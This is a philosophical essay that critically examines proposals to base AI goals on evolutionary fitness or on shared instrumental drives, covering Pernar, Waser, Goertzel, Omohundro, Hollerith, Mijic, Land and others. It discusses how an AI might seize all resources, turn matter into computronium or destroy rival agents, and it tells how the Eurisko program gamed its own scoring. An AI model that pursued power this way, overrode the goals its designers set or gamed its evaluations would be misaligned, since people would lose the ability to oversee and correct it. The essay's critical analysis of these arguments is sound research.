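This derivation assumes that AIs will compete under something like natural selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine a recent argument by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks that rests on a similar assumption, and find it uncompelling as it stands. They point out that an evolutionary process can be more or less Darwinian. If engineers decide which systems to copy, the traits that spread will be those the engineers like, much as dog breeders have produced dogs that are friendly to people. Even fierce competition would only make fitness a useful means to an AI's goals. An AI that wanted to cure diseases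 would have a reason to stay competitive until it had cured them, but that wouldn't give it a reason to value competitiveness more than the patients.

Pernar then tests the conclusion on an innocent instruction, "do good". An AI that accepted his definition could read this as "increase fitness". More computing power would make it more capable and harder to defeat, so it would convert the available matter and energy into computronium, a hypothetical material that computes as efficiently as matter can. No level of fitness would satisfy the goal, so the process would continue unchecked.

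Specifying whom the AI should benefit doesn't solve the problem. An AI told to "do good toward humanity" could interpret this as "increase the fitness of humanity" and turn the solar system, including Earth, into computronium to protect humanity from alien AIs.

Pernar deserves credit for finding this result and including it in his own paper, where he treats it as a scenario to prevent. But if goodness is whatever increases fitness, an AI that converts the solar system to become fitter is doing good, and there is nothing to repair. His reaction is surely right, but it relies on a standard other than fitness.

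### Bliss, growth and merger

Pernar's fix is to have the AI "treat individual humans as if they were maximally fit", so it would no longer try to raise anyone's fitness.

His theory of suffering determines what this means in practice. An animal's genes contain a model of the state that suited its ancestors, such as being well fed, safe and reproducing, and in animals that learn, memes add to the model. The animal feels joy as it approaches that state and suffers as it moves away, so suffering works as an alarm. The model is only a best guess, because a child's existence is evidence that its parents were fit, but its own fitness is unknown until it has passed on its genes, and by then the environment may have changed.

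The AI would therefore read all of a person's genes and memes and build an environment in which each gene and meme was arguably as fit as it could be. Someone who craved sugar might live where sugar did no harm. With no selection pressure left, the person would always be at their own optimum, unaware of any shortcomings and permanently blissful.

Pernar sees a problem with this too, because people can't grow fitter without selection pressure, and knowing that they will never grow would make them suffer. The AI could give them the illusion of growth, but he rules that out as contrary to their extrapolated volition, in Yudkowsky's sense. He concludes that some suffering is unavoidable and that the AI should put it to use.

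Pernar describes two ways of doing so. The AI could allow only as much suffering as people would have felt anyway from being unable to grow, meaning to become fitter, and direct that suffering towards their growth. Or it could allow any amount of suffering in return for much faster growth, provided it gave them at least as much reward. The AI would eventually restore the selection pressures it had suspended, gradually bringing them back to full force. By then it would have put far more effort into its own fitness than any human had, and would be the fittest entity a person could know of. He expects that people will want to merge with it, since they also want to be fitter.

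He admits that this doesn't sound appealing from a human perspective. He compares it to Nirvana in Buddhism, and softens it by making growth optional, an idea he takes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The final goal that he proposes for the AI has three parts:

1. Minimise all involuntary human suffering.
2. Direct whatever suffering is unavoidable towards growth.
3. Reward voluntary suffering that contributes to a person's growth with at least as much joy.

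### Whether the result is still a fitness goal

Pernar brings in concern for humans from outside the theory of selection to repair the derivation. Selection did not single out humans, and a few pages earlier he compared them unfavourably with cockroaches. Someone fond of cockroaches could follow every step up to the runaway result and then instruct the AI to treat individual cockroaches as if they were maximally fit. The ban on illusory growth and the freedom to decline growth are decent rules that respect what people want, but they also come from outside the theory.

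Fitness remains mainly in the definitions. Suffering and joy depend on a person's distance from the model in their genes and memes, whereas growth is an "absolute increase" in actual fitness. The two measures can conflict because a model that suited people's ancestors may not suit them now. For example, a large dessert can bring joy under this definition without improving a person's chances of leaving descendants. An absolute increase is also hard to define, since fitness depends on the environment. Pernar's AI builds the environments, so it could make people fitter simply by changing the surroundings in which it measures them.

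The goal also has gaps that a capable AI might exploit. Its wording doesn't require the AI to keep any humans alive, and if there were none, there would be no involuntary human suffering. Pernar presents the scheme as honouring humanity's extrapolated wishes, which would presumably exclude a painless extinction, but the goal itself doesn't mention those wishes.

More seriously, the goal conflicts with the argument that led to it. Suppose the friendly AI could defend itself better by using up resources that people need. Its goal requires it to spare the people, so by Pernar's earlier reasoning it should lose to a rival that would use those resources. If that reasoning is correct, his friendly AI won't last. If it is wrong, perhaps because the friendly AI could gain such a lead that no rival ever catches up, then an AI doesn't have to make fitness its goal, and designers can choose another.

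Pernar's guardian AI probably relies on such a lead, since he expects it to become the fittest entity. But it would pursue fitness as a means of looking after people. He sets no limit on how much matter it may convert to do this, so the computronium problem could return as a matter of security. He ends up with a humane goal about suffering and personal development, and an evolutionary theory of what causes suffering. The theory doesn't supply that goal, though it may be useful to somebody who already has it.

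### Continued co-existence

Pernar kept working on the idea, and by about 2009 he was defending a different version in online debates. He still held that whatever increases fitness is good. But he now claimed that compassion is a condition of lasting existence, and that any sufficiently rational mind would recognise this. The argument has three steps:

1. Existing is preferable to not existing.
2. A rational agent acts on principles that it could want everyone to follow, as the philosopher Immanuel Kant required.
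3. The preference for existing therefore has to include others as well, and the AI's goal becomes to "ensure continued co-existence".

He added that a very advanced AI would correct a bad goal by itself. If its designers gave it a goal without compassion, it would suspect that the goal was irrational and reinterpret it.

This version improves on *Benevolence* in one respect, by trying to argue for the concern with others that *Benevolence* added without argument. Pernar was also open about his assumptions. He said that two acts of will, the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, are enough to get past Hume's gap between facts and values.

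Pernar's critics denied that every AI would share those desires in the form his argument needed. They gave the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. That goal would allow the AI's own parts to become paperclips, and it would not require that anybody else could adopt the AI's principle. Pernar replied that any being with a goal has to exist at least long enough to achieve it. That is true, but it makes existence only a means to that goal.

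In the Kantian step, the universal version of "preserve yourself" is "let everyone preserve themselves", and two swimmers could both follow it while fighting over a plank that holds one. To get from there to "preserve each other", an agent must already think that other people's survival matters. The claim that an AI would reinterpret its goal is also doubtful, because an agent that changes its final goal is less likely to achieve the original one. For this reason, Bostrom lists keeping one's goals unchanged among the things that almost any agent has reason to want.

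Pernar argued that compassion is universal, since Zoroaster, Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus taught it in places far apart. One critic answered that all four were human, so their agreement might reflect only a common biology, and that signs of a sense of justice in dogs and wolves would be better evidence. But dogs and wolves also evolved in groups whose members needed one another, whereas a superintelligence might not need anyone. Pernar also quoted Charles Darwin's suggestion that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat other tribes. If so, compassion spread partly because it helped groups defeat outsiders, which gives little reason to expect an AI to show compassion to anyone outside its own group.

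Co-existence is also a weak requirement. Prisoners co-exist with guards, and farmers actively ensure their continued co-existence with chickens. Pernar would no doubt reject both as models for life with a superintelligence, and compassion would be a good reason to reject them, but the formula doesn't include compassion.

These debates were partly about whether people can escape evolution. One opponent argued that humans can't compete with a superintelligence, so their best chance is a system powerful enough to end evolutionary competition. Pernar compared this to hovering a space shuttle at ten kilometres, which works until the fuel runs out. The comparison assumes that selection pressure continues however complete the AI's control is, so it is much less apt if a singleton can prevent rivals from appearing.

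### Waser's ethics as an attractor

In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, presented at a symposium on biologically inspired AI architectures, Mark Waser (2008) proposed a different way to get from evolution to a friendly AI. He argued that intelligent machines threaten our freedom and existence unless we teach them how to be nice to us and why they should be. The difficulty is that humans have several moral systems, which conflict on all but the simplest issues. Waser thought they conflict because each is incompletely evolved and its followers have generalised it wrongly. He thought that beneath them is a universal ethics that is an "attractor" in the space of intelligent behaviour, whereas most people infer from the conflict that morality has no simple foundation.

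An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system moves from anywhere nearby. A marble released on the side of a bowl rolls around and settles at the bottom. In symbols, if x(t) is the state of the system at time t, and A is an attractor, then there is a surrounding region B, called the basin, such that

if x(0) is in B, then x(t) approaches A as t increases.

In ethics, the idea is that societies without some form of cooperative behaviour tend to collapse or adopt one, and that new societies develop one as they grow. This would give selfish agents a reason to become ethical, whatever their final goals. An attractor would draw in any agent that began within its basin, whereas Pernar's first paper had to add humans explicitly.

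Goertzel (2008), in *Ethics as an Attractor*, took the claim seriously and tried to make it more exact, because he thought Waser had not defined ethics very precisely. He says an agent has an ethics if it follows a code of behaviour it could have acted without, can work out what it would have done without the code, and does things for others because of the code that it otherwise would not have done. As an example, he describes how, at five, he gave his little sister a toy he was enjoying and remarked that it sometimes feels good to do something for someone else that you don't want to do.

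Goertzel reads the attractor claim as implying only that a society that *almost* has ethics will come to have it. Other societies may not, since there may be other attractors with very different properties. To show that an AI will end up ethical, someone would have to establish that it starts close enough to ethics to be drawn toward it.

### The problem of unequal powers

Goertzel's main objection is that the argument seems to fail when some members of a society are vastly more capable than the rest. Oppression among humans is arguably unstable because the oppressed are roughly as able as their oppressors and will eventually revolt. He imagines a society something like that of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, with a ruling class that really is smarter and stronger and that recruits or kills any able person born among the ruled. After some generations there would be pressure to behave ethically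 within each class, but not between them. The attractor in such a society might be cooperation within each class and exploitation of the weak by the strong.

Goertzel thinks nothing like this has happened among humans because all humans have the same basic architecture and similar mental resources. AIs may differ from one another, and from us, in either respect. He therefore accepts only a restricted version, in which ethics may be an attractor among agents of roughly equal ability.

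Waser replied in a comment on the post that slavery is a counterexample. He said slave societies ended because slavery is less economically viable than ethical cooperation, particularly in the long run, and not because enslaved people revolted. This gave him hope. Goertzel replied that enslaved people did not have drastically lower abilities, despite what racists believed, so the case doesn't test his objection.

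Goertzel's argument is stronger. Even if Waser's history is right, free workers were worth cooperating with because they could produce things that others wanted. A superintelligence that could build a machine to do any job better and more cheaply would not have that reason to cooperate with people. Goertzel's restriction excludes the case that matters most for AI safety, because a superintelligence is by definition far more capable than the humans around it.

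In a separate essay, Goertzel distinguishes the question of which moral systems are likely to survive among artificial general intelligences from the question of how to create such intelligences so that they act on a morality we consider desirable. Waser's attractor would answer both questions if the surviving morality were also desirable. In Goertzel's example of a two-class society, the surviving morality is not desirable, at least for the lower class.

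### Morality defined by what it does

In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) adopts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality's function, which is "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". Waser wants designers to give an AI the intention of fulfilling this function, with built-in emotions to support it.

Waser answers Hume's is-ought gap by arguing that an agent's own intentions supply the missing premise. If an AI intends to make cooperative social life possible, then it ought to keep its promises. That reasoning from end to means is sound, but Waser chose the end for the AI. The definition also leaves open what the cooperation is for. A pirate crew with strict rules about sharing loot has suppressed much of its members' selfishness, but it still attacks other ships.

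The paper also addresses an objection about unequal power. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had warned that AIs would probably seek resources as ruthlessly as human sociopaths unless their designers gave them goals that ruled this out. Waser replied in 2008 that humans are proof to the contrary, because any agent with enough foresight realises that ignoring others works only until they prepare to fight back. In 2010, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman asked what would happen if the AI were so powerful that others couldn't threaten it. Waser answers in this paper that many diverse agents outperform a single immense one, so sociability will always *eventually* become a stronger drive than sociopathy, whether or not anybody can threaten the AI.

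Diversity plausibly helps with many problems, but it doesn't follow that the diverse agents would include humans. A superintelligence could create a varied population of AIs and consult them instead. Waser also concedes that a poorly designed AI could be sociopathic "for long enough to be a problem". This matters because an attractor that AIs reach only after wiping out humanity would not help anyone alive now.

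Waser therefore relies on design more than on evolution. Guilt and shame usually restrain human greed, and humans can't edit those emotions out of themselves, but an AI with full access to its own code could. Waser cites Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by usefulness. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually found that one rule had reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program produced a valuable conjecture. Lenat had to put a small part of the code where the program couldn't change it. Waser would protect an AI's moral emotions in a similar way.

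He also suggests how to measure morality. Almost any agent benefits from survival, self-improvement, rationality, efficiency, community, reproduction and protection from fraud. An action is moral, on this account, to the extent that it helps other individuals to achieve these things. A simple version would score an action a as

M(a) = Σᵢ Σ_g w_g × Δᵢ,g(a)

where Δᵢ,g(a) is how much the action helps or hinders individual i with goal g, and w_g is the weight given to that goal. Survival is one item among several here, and the AI is to promote it in others. The weights matter a great deal, since an action might improve a community's efficiency while putting some of its members at risk. Waser counts it as an advantage that the method can model the different moralities of different political groups, presumably by giving each group its own weights. If so, the method describes the disagreement between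 them, and a designer still has to decide whose weights to use.

Unlike Pernar, Waser gives humans no special place. He objects to Yudkowsky's proposal because it would extrapolate the wishes of humanity alone, and he thinks that an AI willing to sacrifice other civilisations for our safety would mark us as selfish and put us in more danger. He wants a morality that covers all intelligent selves, biological or artificial. This is more consistent than explicitly adding humanity to the goal, but it protects humans only as members of a community that might consist mostly of machines.

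To keep that community stable, Waser adds an unbreakable emotional rule that no self will want to be without peer. He thinks entities of unmatched power and size do a community more harm than good, and gives large corporations and captured governments as current examples. He also agrees with Francesco Cortese that maximising the number of diverse others may be the only way to ensure humanity's survival. Cortese's *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping humans and self-improving AI roughly equal by enhancing human intelligence between rounds of AI improvement.

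Waser's rule and Cortese's plan are both meant to secure the condition under which Goertzel thought ethics might be an attractor. They also move the proposal far from fitness as a goal. An AI that followed Waser's rule would have to turn down opportunities to outgrow its rivals, so selection would favour AIs without the rule wherever outgrowing rivals made an AI more likely to survive and multiply.

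## Turning goals useful to every agent into final goals

Waser used his list of things that benefit almost any agent, such as survival, efficiency and self-improvement, as a measure of how well an AI treats others. Richard Hollerith and Roko Mijic had already gone further and proposed making things of this kind final goals. An agent that wants gold and an agent that wants happiness both need energy and knowledge first, so the value of energy and knowledge doesn't seem to depend on any particular agent's tastes. An AI that valued them for their own sake would apparently have a goal its designers hadn't chosen arbitrarily.

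### Omohundro's basic AI drives

Omohundro described these common means in 2008, four years before Bostrom's list. He imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It would want money because chess books, tutoring and extra computing power would help it win, and all of them cost money. If it learned about banks, it would have no qualms about robbing people at cash machines. If it found untapped resources in space, it would use them for chess too. Omohundro based his comparison of AIs with sociopaths on this example, and he argued that hardly any of the reasoning depends on the goal being chess.

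Omohundro's "basic AI drives" are to improve oneself, to be rational, to preserve one's utility function, to protect oneself and to acquire resources. He calls them drives because they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. A system can ignore a drive, but it will then make less progress towards its goal.

Omohundro meant his list as a warning, and he later wrote that AIs need goals aligned with human values. Hollerith and Mijic start from much the same list and recommend it. One reader at the time suggested that all three men had found the same idea and given it different names. The lists overlap, but identifying goals that most agents would pursue doesn't amount to recommending them.

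### Goal system zero

Hollerith was a persistent critic of Yudkowsky in the comments of the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In comments posted as Richard_Hollerith2, he compares an agent that wants as many novel experiences as possible with one that wants as many gold atoms as possible. He says that their first moves will be the same:

1. Secure a supply of electricity and whatever else the agent needs to keep running.
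2. Gain control over its own intelligence, for instance by learning to rewrite its source code reliably.
3. Look for other agents nearby, work out their goals and their ability to compete, and negotiate where possible to avoid outcomes that leave everyone worse off.
4. Check its model of reality and extend it, for example to physics in extreme gravity or ten billion light years away.

Goal system zero is the view that everyone should pursue these things "as an end in themselves". More exactly, everyone should maximise the ability of the space, time, matter and energy under their control to do what is on the list. On his website, Hollerith reduced this to two tasks. The first is to make the goal-pursuing process more secure and robust, which he thought would probably mean sending machines out from Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second is to refine that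 process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

Hollerith said that he therefore valued friendship, love, health, justice and his own survival only as means. When Yudkowsky wrote that the question of what is fun should shape a billion galaxies, Hollerith objected that devoting them to fun would squander them just as much as devoting them to experiments in pain. He saw no need to care what, if anything, engineered intelligences would experience, since their designers would have proofs that the source code was correct.

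Hollerith argues for this goal by appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that a simple set of beliefs is better than a complicated one if all else is equal. He applies the rule to values too. In his view, beliefs about the world should grow more complicated as evidence comes in, but nothing counts as evidence for or against a value, so there is no reason for a system of values to grow. He does not argue from the usefulness of common means, because he thinks high usefulness is not a good reason to value something for its own sake. He says he mentions these means because they are the quickest way to explain the goal.

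Simplicity is a weak guide here. Scientists prefer a simple theory to a complicated one that fits the same data, partly because the complicated one is more likely to have been fitted to accidents in the data and so to fail on new observations. By Hollerith's own account, values have no data to fit. Simplicity also doesn't favor goal system zero in particular, since "make as much gold as possible" is shorter than his list of four tasks.

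Hollerith's complaint about squandered potential is more appealing, but potential has to be for something. He wrote that a universe devoted to fun would leave little for things that "might be actually important". The possibility that such things exist would be a good reason to gather knowledge and keep options open while working out what they are. But security and knowledge would then be means of finding and achieving what is important, as they are for everyone else.

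In his most careful definition, Hollerith said that he cared only about permanent effects, or more strictly, about effects that cause nothing further. This is hard to reconcile with a goal made up of things like a power supply or knowledge that helps an agent defend itself, which matter because of what they cause. Hollerith adopted goal system zero in 1992 and eventually wrote about his loyalty to it in the past tense.

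### Universal instrumental values

Mijic, a transhumanist blogger, reached a similar list in 2008 by a more explicit procedure. He looked for "universal instrumental values", such as creativity, that agents would find useful whatever their final goals, and proposed that we adopt them as final goals. He contrasted them with the philosopher William Frankena's list of goods, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge and wisdom. Mijic considered his own values more objective because they would not depend on what one kind of creature happens to like.

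In *Invisible Frameworks*, an essay of 22 August 2008, Yudkowsky points out that nothing is useful to literally every possible agent. Suppose that pressing a green button brings some benefit. However large the benefit, there could be a mind whose only goal is that nobody press the green button. He therefore considers a weaker rule that requires only a large majority of agents. One way to write this is to give each possible agent i a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and to accept a means m if

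Σ pᵢ × 1[m helps agent i] ≥ τ

where τ is the required majority, say 0.9. A button that dispenses free energy would probably pass.

Someone has to choose the weights, the majority and the descriptions of the means before the rule gives any answer. If the weights favour agents with modest goals that they can complete by Tuesday, a supply of energy lasting a million years may fail. "Get energy" may pass where "get oil" does not. Yudkowsky allows that the question has a single answer once these choices are fixed, but the universe doesn't make the choices. (He also argued that caring about universality is itself one preference among others, which Mijic later conceded.)

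### Driving with no destination

Yudkowsky's main objection is that a means has no point when nobody wants what it leads to. The chocolate lover in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* had no reason to drive to the shop once its chocolate was gone, but someone who had made driving a final goal would drive anyway. Nearly every intelligent agent finds travel useful, so an AI built on Mijic's rule might fly starships around without any reason to reach a destination.

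Keeping the original goal as well doesn't solve the problem, because the agent then counts the means twice. Suppose chocolate is worth 1. A shop one mile away has a 0.9 chance of stocking it, and a shop five miles away has a 0.8 chance. An agent that wants only chocolate compares 0.9 with 0.8 and goes to the nearer shop. Now add a final goal of driving, worth 0.05 a mile:

Near shop: 0.9 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.95

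Far shop: 0.8 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.05

The agent drives to the far shop, although it is less likely to get chocolate there and uses more fuel on the way. The expected value of the chocolate already included all the benefits of driving, so the extra 0.05 a mile rewards driving that achieves nothing.

Mijic might answer that "drive a car" is too narrow to count and that only broad things like creativity qualify. Yudkowsky replies that Mijic had no written procedure for telling the two apart. He thinks Mijic felt uncomfortable about including driving and looked for a reason to exclude it, but felt no such discomfort about creativity because people like creativity. Yudkowsky calls this anthropomorphic optimism, which means expecting a nonhuman process to settle on things that humans find appealing. This criticism seems right, because if human approval decides which items stay on the list, the list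 is a selection of human values.

Goal system zero partly avoids the example, since Hollerith wants agents to maximise what they are *able* to do. His AI need not fly its starships in circles and could instead keep them fuelled and ready, and build more. But it would use them only to secure more matter or learn more physics.

An agent with an ordinary goal can also judge when it has enough of a means to that goal. A hospital needs a backup generator and perhaps a second one, but at some point another nurse would save more lives than another generator. An agent that wants security for its own sake has no further goal by which to judge how much security is enough. It can weigh security against knowledge, but the list doesn't specify how much of one is worth how much of the other. Nor does it specify which facts about reality are worth knowing, so even the number of grains of sand on Boracay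 could count.

### Destroying all other agents

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay gave a harsher example than the car. Removing other agents would help with almost any goal, because they may want different things and compete for the same resources. The procedure would therefore seem to turn "destroy all other agents" into a final goal. The reader suspected that Mijic had never considered this goal, for the same reason that he had never considered driving.

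Another commenter replied that this ignores the downsides of fighting, and that animals seldom wage war on the rest of their species because they normally have more productive things to do. This is a fair point about animals, which risk injury in every fight, but it is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which might be able to eliminate its rivals with little risk or effort. Hollerith's list includes negotiation, but only "when possible" and only to avoid outcomes that are bad for both sides. An agent strong enough to win without much loss would have no such outcome to avoid.

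Turning a means into a final goal can also remove an agent's reason to stop. An agent that only wants rivals out of its way can stop once they no longer threaten it, but one that values their destruction for its own sake has a reason to hunt down even the last harmless rival.

### Why shared means do not imply a shared goal

Mijic first wrote that, if the world is as he described, a very large collection of agents will eventually agree on the right thing to do. Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments on Mijic's blog. An agent that wants as much suffering as possible and one that wants as much pleasure as possible would both want the capabilities on Omohundro's list, but each would want them for agents on its own side. Each would accept agents as a whole being less capable if that served its own end better.

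Three imaginary AIs make the point in numbers. Planter wants as many trees as possible, Feller wants as few as possible, and Counter wants to calculate digits of pi. One unit of energy allows Planter to plant one tree, Feller to cut one down, or Counter to calculate one digit. If P, F and C are the units that each of them has, their scores are

Planter: P − F

Feller: F − P

Counter: C

An extra unit of energy raises any agent's own score by 1 if the others' energy stays fixed. Energy is therefore useful to all three agents and passes even a strict version of Mijic's test. The table compares five ways of distributing it.

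| Energy held by Planter, Feller, Counter | Total energy | Planter's score | Feller's score | Counter's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 6, 1, 1 | 8 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| 1, 6, 1 | 8 | −5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Planter likes the third distribution best, Feller the fourth and Counter the fifth. None of them likes the second best, although it has the most total energy, more than seven times as much as the third. An AI that maximised total energy would be pursuing a goal that none of the three has.

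Mijic answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that a very large set of agents, *each considered in isolation*, would arrive at the same idea of the right thing to do. That is true of Planter, Feller and Counter, who would all say "get energy for me". But "me" refers to a different agent each time, so their goals can conflict, just as two chess players who both want to win can't both succeed.

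Anyone who turns the shared means into a final goal has to replace "me" with something. If "me" becomes the AI, the AI will want power for itself. If "me" becomes everyone, the AI will help Feller as readily as Planter, and murderers as readily as their victims. Under Hollerith's wording, each agent must improve the matter under its own control, so two followers of goal system zero could have word-for-word the same goal and still fight over a star.

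Shulman's second objection was that avoiding transformation into goal system zero is itself something nearly every agent has reason to want. Hollerith answered that the same is true of coherent extrapolated volition and almost any other goal. This is a reasonable defence of his own position, since he never claimed that usefulness justified the goal, but it doesn't help Mijic. If keeping one's final goals is useful to nearly every agent, then under Mijic's rule agents should both value keeping their current goals and replace them.

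Mijic's defenders could respond that goal preservation doesn't belong on the list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague argue that being rational about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent might even gain by visibly changing them, for instance to make its promises believable. If this is right, Shulman's second objection is much weaker. But one of Omohundro's original drives would also be doubtful, which is awkward for a proposal to build permanent goals out of such a list.

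### Replies on behalf of the proposal

One reply is that natural selection has already done what Mijic suggested, since it left people wanting food and sex for their own sake. Turning a means into an end can't be absurd if most human values arose that way. But animals evolved a direct liking for food because they couldn't work out what eating does for their descendants. A superintelligence could work out such things, so it wouldn't need to value the means for their own sake.

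A sympathetic reader suggested that Mijic was trying to protect the enjoyment people get from doing things, not only from having them done. If every wish came true instantly and without effort, something would be missing. A climber wants to reach the summit, but usually not by helicopter. This is a good argument for adding effort and skill to the friendships and pleasures on Frankena's list of things worth having, but not for replacing that list with security and resources.

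Others hope that an AI devoted to common means would produce something valuable as a side effect. A civilisation spread across many stars can't wait years for instructions from a central computer whenever something goes wrong. It would need intelligence nearly everywhere, adapted to local conditions, and so perhaps many distinct individuals. This is possible, and would be better than a universe of identical machinery. But those individuals might feel nothing, or might spend their lives anxious about the next attack. Goal system zero ranks these outcomes equal to a happy one unless happiness makes the individuals more effective.

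Some commenters also thought that a conscious, self-improving AI would arrive at goal system zero unaided. It would see through the arbitrariness of its other goals, much as people who meditate say they can see through their desires. Even if an AI did this, it would have no obvious reason to put energy and security in their place. A monk who gives up worldly desires does not normally start acquiring power stations. (Nick Land reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, arguing that under open-ended competition the distinction between means and ends breaks down.)

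Mijic's best defence was that his critics had mistaken the purpose of the idea. He said he was exploring universal instrumental values to formalise the philosophy of transhumanism, which might matter if technology transformed the world slowly and without a superintelligence. He described the work as very limited and unfinished. He thought it would be "far too dangerous" to use any brand new philosophical idea, including his own, to write the goals of a self-improving AI. He recommended giving such an AI the values people already have, for example through coherent extrapolated volition.

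## The argument that any other goal will be outcompeted

Mijic's advice to give a superintelligence the values people already have assumes that such an AI could withstand competition. Several writers doubt this. An AI that cares about people, paperclips or anything else besides its own success has to use resources on them, and these writers expect a rival that doesn't to replace it sooner or later. They warn designers that if they don't make survival and capability the AI's final goal now, competition will remove whatever goal they choose instead. This warning is practical and doesn't depend on survival being good or objective.

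### Attachment to humans as a handicap

Tyler, in *Handicapped Superintelligence*, applies the warning to plans for wiring AIs to obey humans. He illustrates the danger with a scene from *Superman II* in which an evil alien realizes that Superman cares about humans and uses this to attack him. He also worries that an AI that keeps humans around may stay close to Earth, where large meteorites are a danger, because humans are poor space travellers. Tyler borrows Hollerith's phrase "moral contaminants" for departures from the most fundamental goal. He takes nature's goal to be entropy production, and thinks almost any departure from it is likely to be a competitive weakness.

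Tyler thinks we probably won't meet another civilisation soon, but may well meet one eventually. If two superintelligences with incompatible goals met, he thinks one would probably drive out the other. The choice of goal might be permanent, so he wants designers to consider this possibility before they choose.

The meteorite example is weak, because an AI that values human lives also has good reason to deflect meteorites and settle people on other planets. The hostage problem is more serious, because enemies can threaten whatever an agent cares about outside itself. But they can also threaten the agent's survival. A robber with a gun gets most from a victim who values nothing above staying alive, and an AI that valued only its own survival might likewise give up everything else when a stronger rival threatened to destroy it.

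### Land on means that become ends

Tyler treats the goal as something that designers choose and that later puts the AI at a competitive disadvantage. The philosopher Nick Land thinks the goal would not stay fixed. Omohundro's list of drives includes self-preservation, resources, efficiency and better thinking, all as means to other goals. Land holds that selection turns these means into ends, and that nature has never produced final values in any other way. Intelligence improves all the other means, so he expects open-ended competition to produce minds that want more intelligence above all, though he doesn't claim that they would be kind.

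Selection has certainly turned some means into ends, but it has done so piecemeal. It gave humans curiosity, but also a taste for sugar, gossip and warm baths, and most people's appetite for thinking is weaker than their appetite for these.

Land also takes the absence of large, independent-minded brains for most of the history of life as a sign that a powerful mind is very hard to enslave to a fixed purpose. A simpler explanation is that brains use a lot of energy, and the benefits of a big one may not outweigh this until animals can learn from one another. Humans use their brains for things that reduce their fitness, such as contraception, so evolution's control over them is incomplete. But people who worry about AI cite the same fact as evidence that designers may fail to control what they build, and it doesn't show that minds that escape control go on to value intelligence.

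### The April 2026 essay

The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace restated Land's view in April 2026 in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Lumpenspace accepts that very strange minds are possible and that a superintelligence need not adopt human morality, but disputes the expectation that an AI which keeps improving itself will keep a narrow goal from its training, such as making paperclips. Lumpenspace argues that among agents competing in rich environments, those whose goals involve intelligence, open options and better models of the world have "a systematic Darwinian advantage".

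The argument is that a narrow goal puts an AI at a disadvantage mostly because the AI has to keep reinterpreting the goal as its picture of the world changes. To an office worker, a paperclip is a piece of bent wire. A physicist might describe it as a lattice of iron atoms, and a later theory might describe it in terms nobody has thought of yet. A paperclip maximiser has to work out what counts as a paperclip under each new description. It also has to resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals that pursue capability directly.

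This disadvantage is probably real, but it may be tiny. A paper company's staff have to remember what paper is, but that doesn't make the company lose to its competitors. A rival whose goal is "more intelligence" also has to decide what counts as intelligence whenever its understanding of minds changes.

Lumpenspace's other evidence is that the human urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the oldest light in the universe. This suggests that goals broaden as intelligence grows. But the essay also mentions monasteries and birth control, which are poor examples of goals drifting towards those that outcompete the rest.

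Lumpenspace names five findings that would count against the view:

1. Increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world.
2. Systems that modify themselves protect arbitrary inherited goals and don't drift towards expanding their options.
3. In complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets.
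4. Reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals in humans or AIs.
5. A singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act on it.

The third finding would need a careful experiment, because a narrow agent might lose simply by planning badly. A fair test would compare two equally capable agents, one that values intelligence for its own sake and one that values it only as a means, but they might behave identically for most of the contest. The fifth finding would come too late to be useful.

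Critics on the forum raised several objections. One argued that the orthogonality thesis is about which minds somebody could build, so it isn't refuted if competition favours some goals over others. Another pointed out that an AI could notice that its goal was an accident of training and not care. People know that evolution made them love their children, and they go on loving them.

A reader of the essay also brought up ants, which are very successful without being clever. If digital agents can copy themselves using very few resources and adopt one another's useful tricks, the winners might be vast numbers of simple agents that change quickly. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the reachable universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

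A related objection is that thinking uses energy, so selection removes any intelligence that doesn't bring in at least as much energy as it uses. Intelligence may keep meeting that test while there are new sources of energy to discover. If technology ever reaches its limits, the most competitive thing might be the simplest probe that can copy itself and consume whatever energy is left. Lumpenspace's defenders answered that intelligence helps obtain energy as well as using it, and that a war between civilisations would reward good strategy. Nobody knows which effect would dominate, but if the critics are right, survival and intelligence are different goals, and competition would eventually favour survival over intelligence.

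### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

Lumpenspace builds on the work of Jessica Taylor, who takes a position between Land's and the standard one. Taylor rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that giving a capable mind a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She also rejects what she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Her obliqueness thesis is that values change with intelligence but don't converge completely, because minds don't divide neatly into beliefs that learning changes and values that it doesn't.

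One of Taylor's arguments is that different mixtures of belief and value can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and rates getting wet as a loss of 1. Her neighbour thinks the chance is 0.3 but rates getting wet as a loss of 2. Going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 0.6 for both, so both take one, and nobody could separate either person's beliefs from their values from this choice alone. Taylor thinks it unlikely that learning would transform one part of such a mixture and leave the other fixed.

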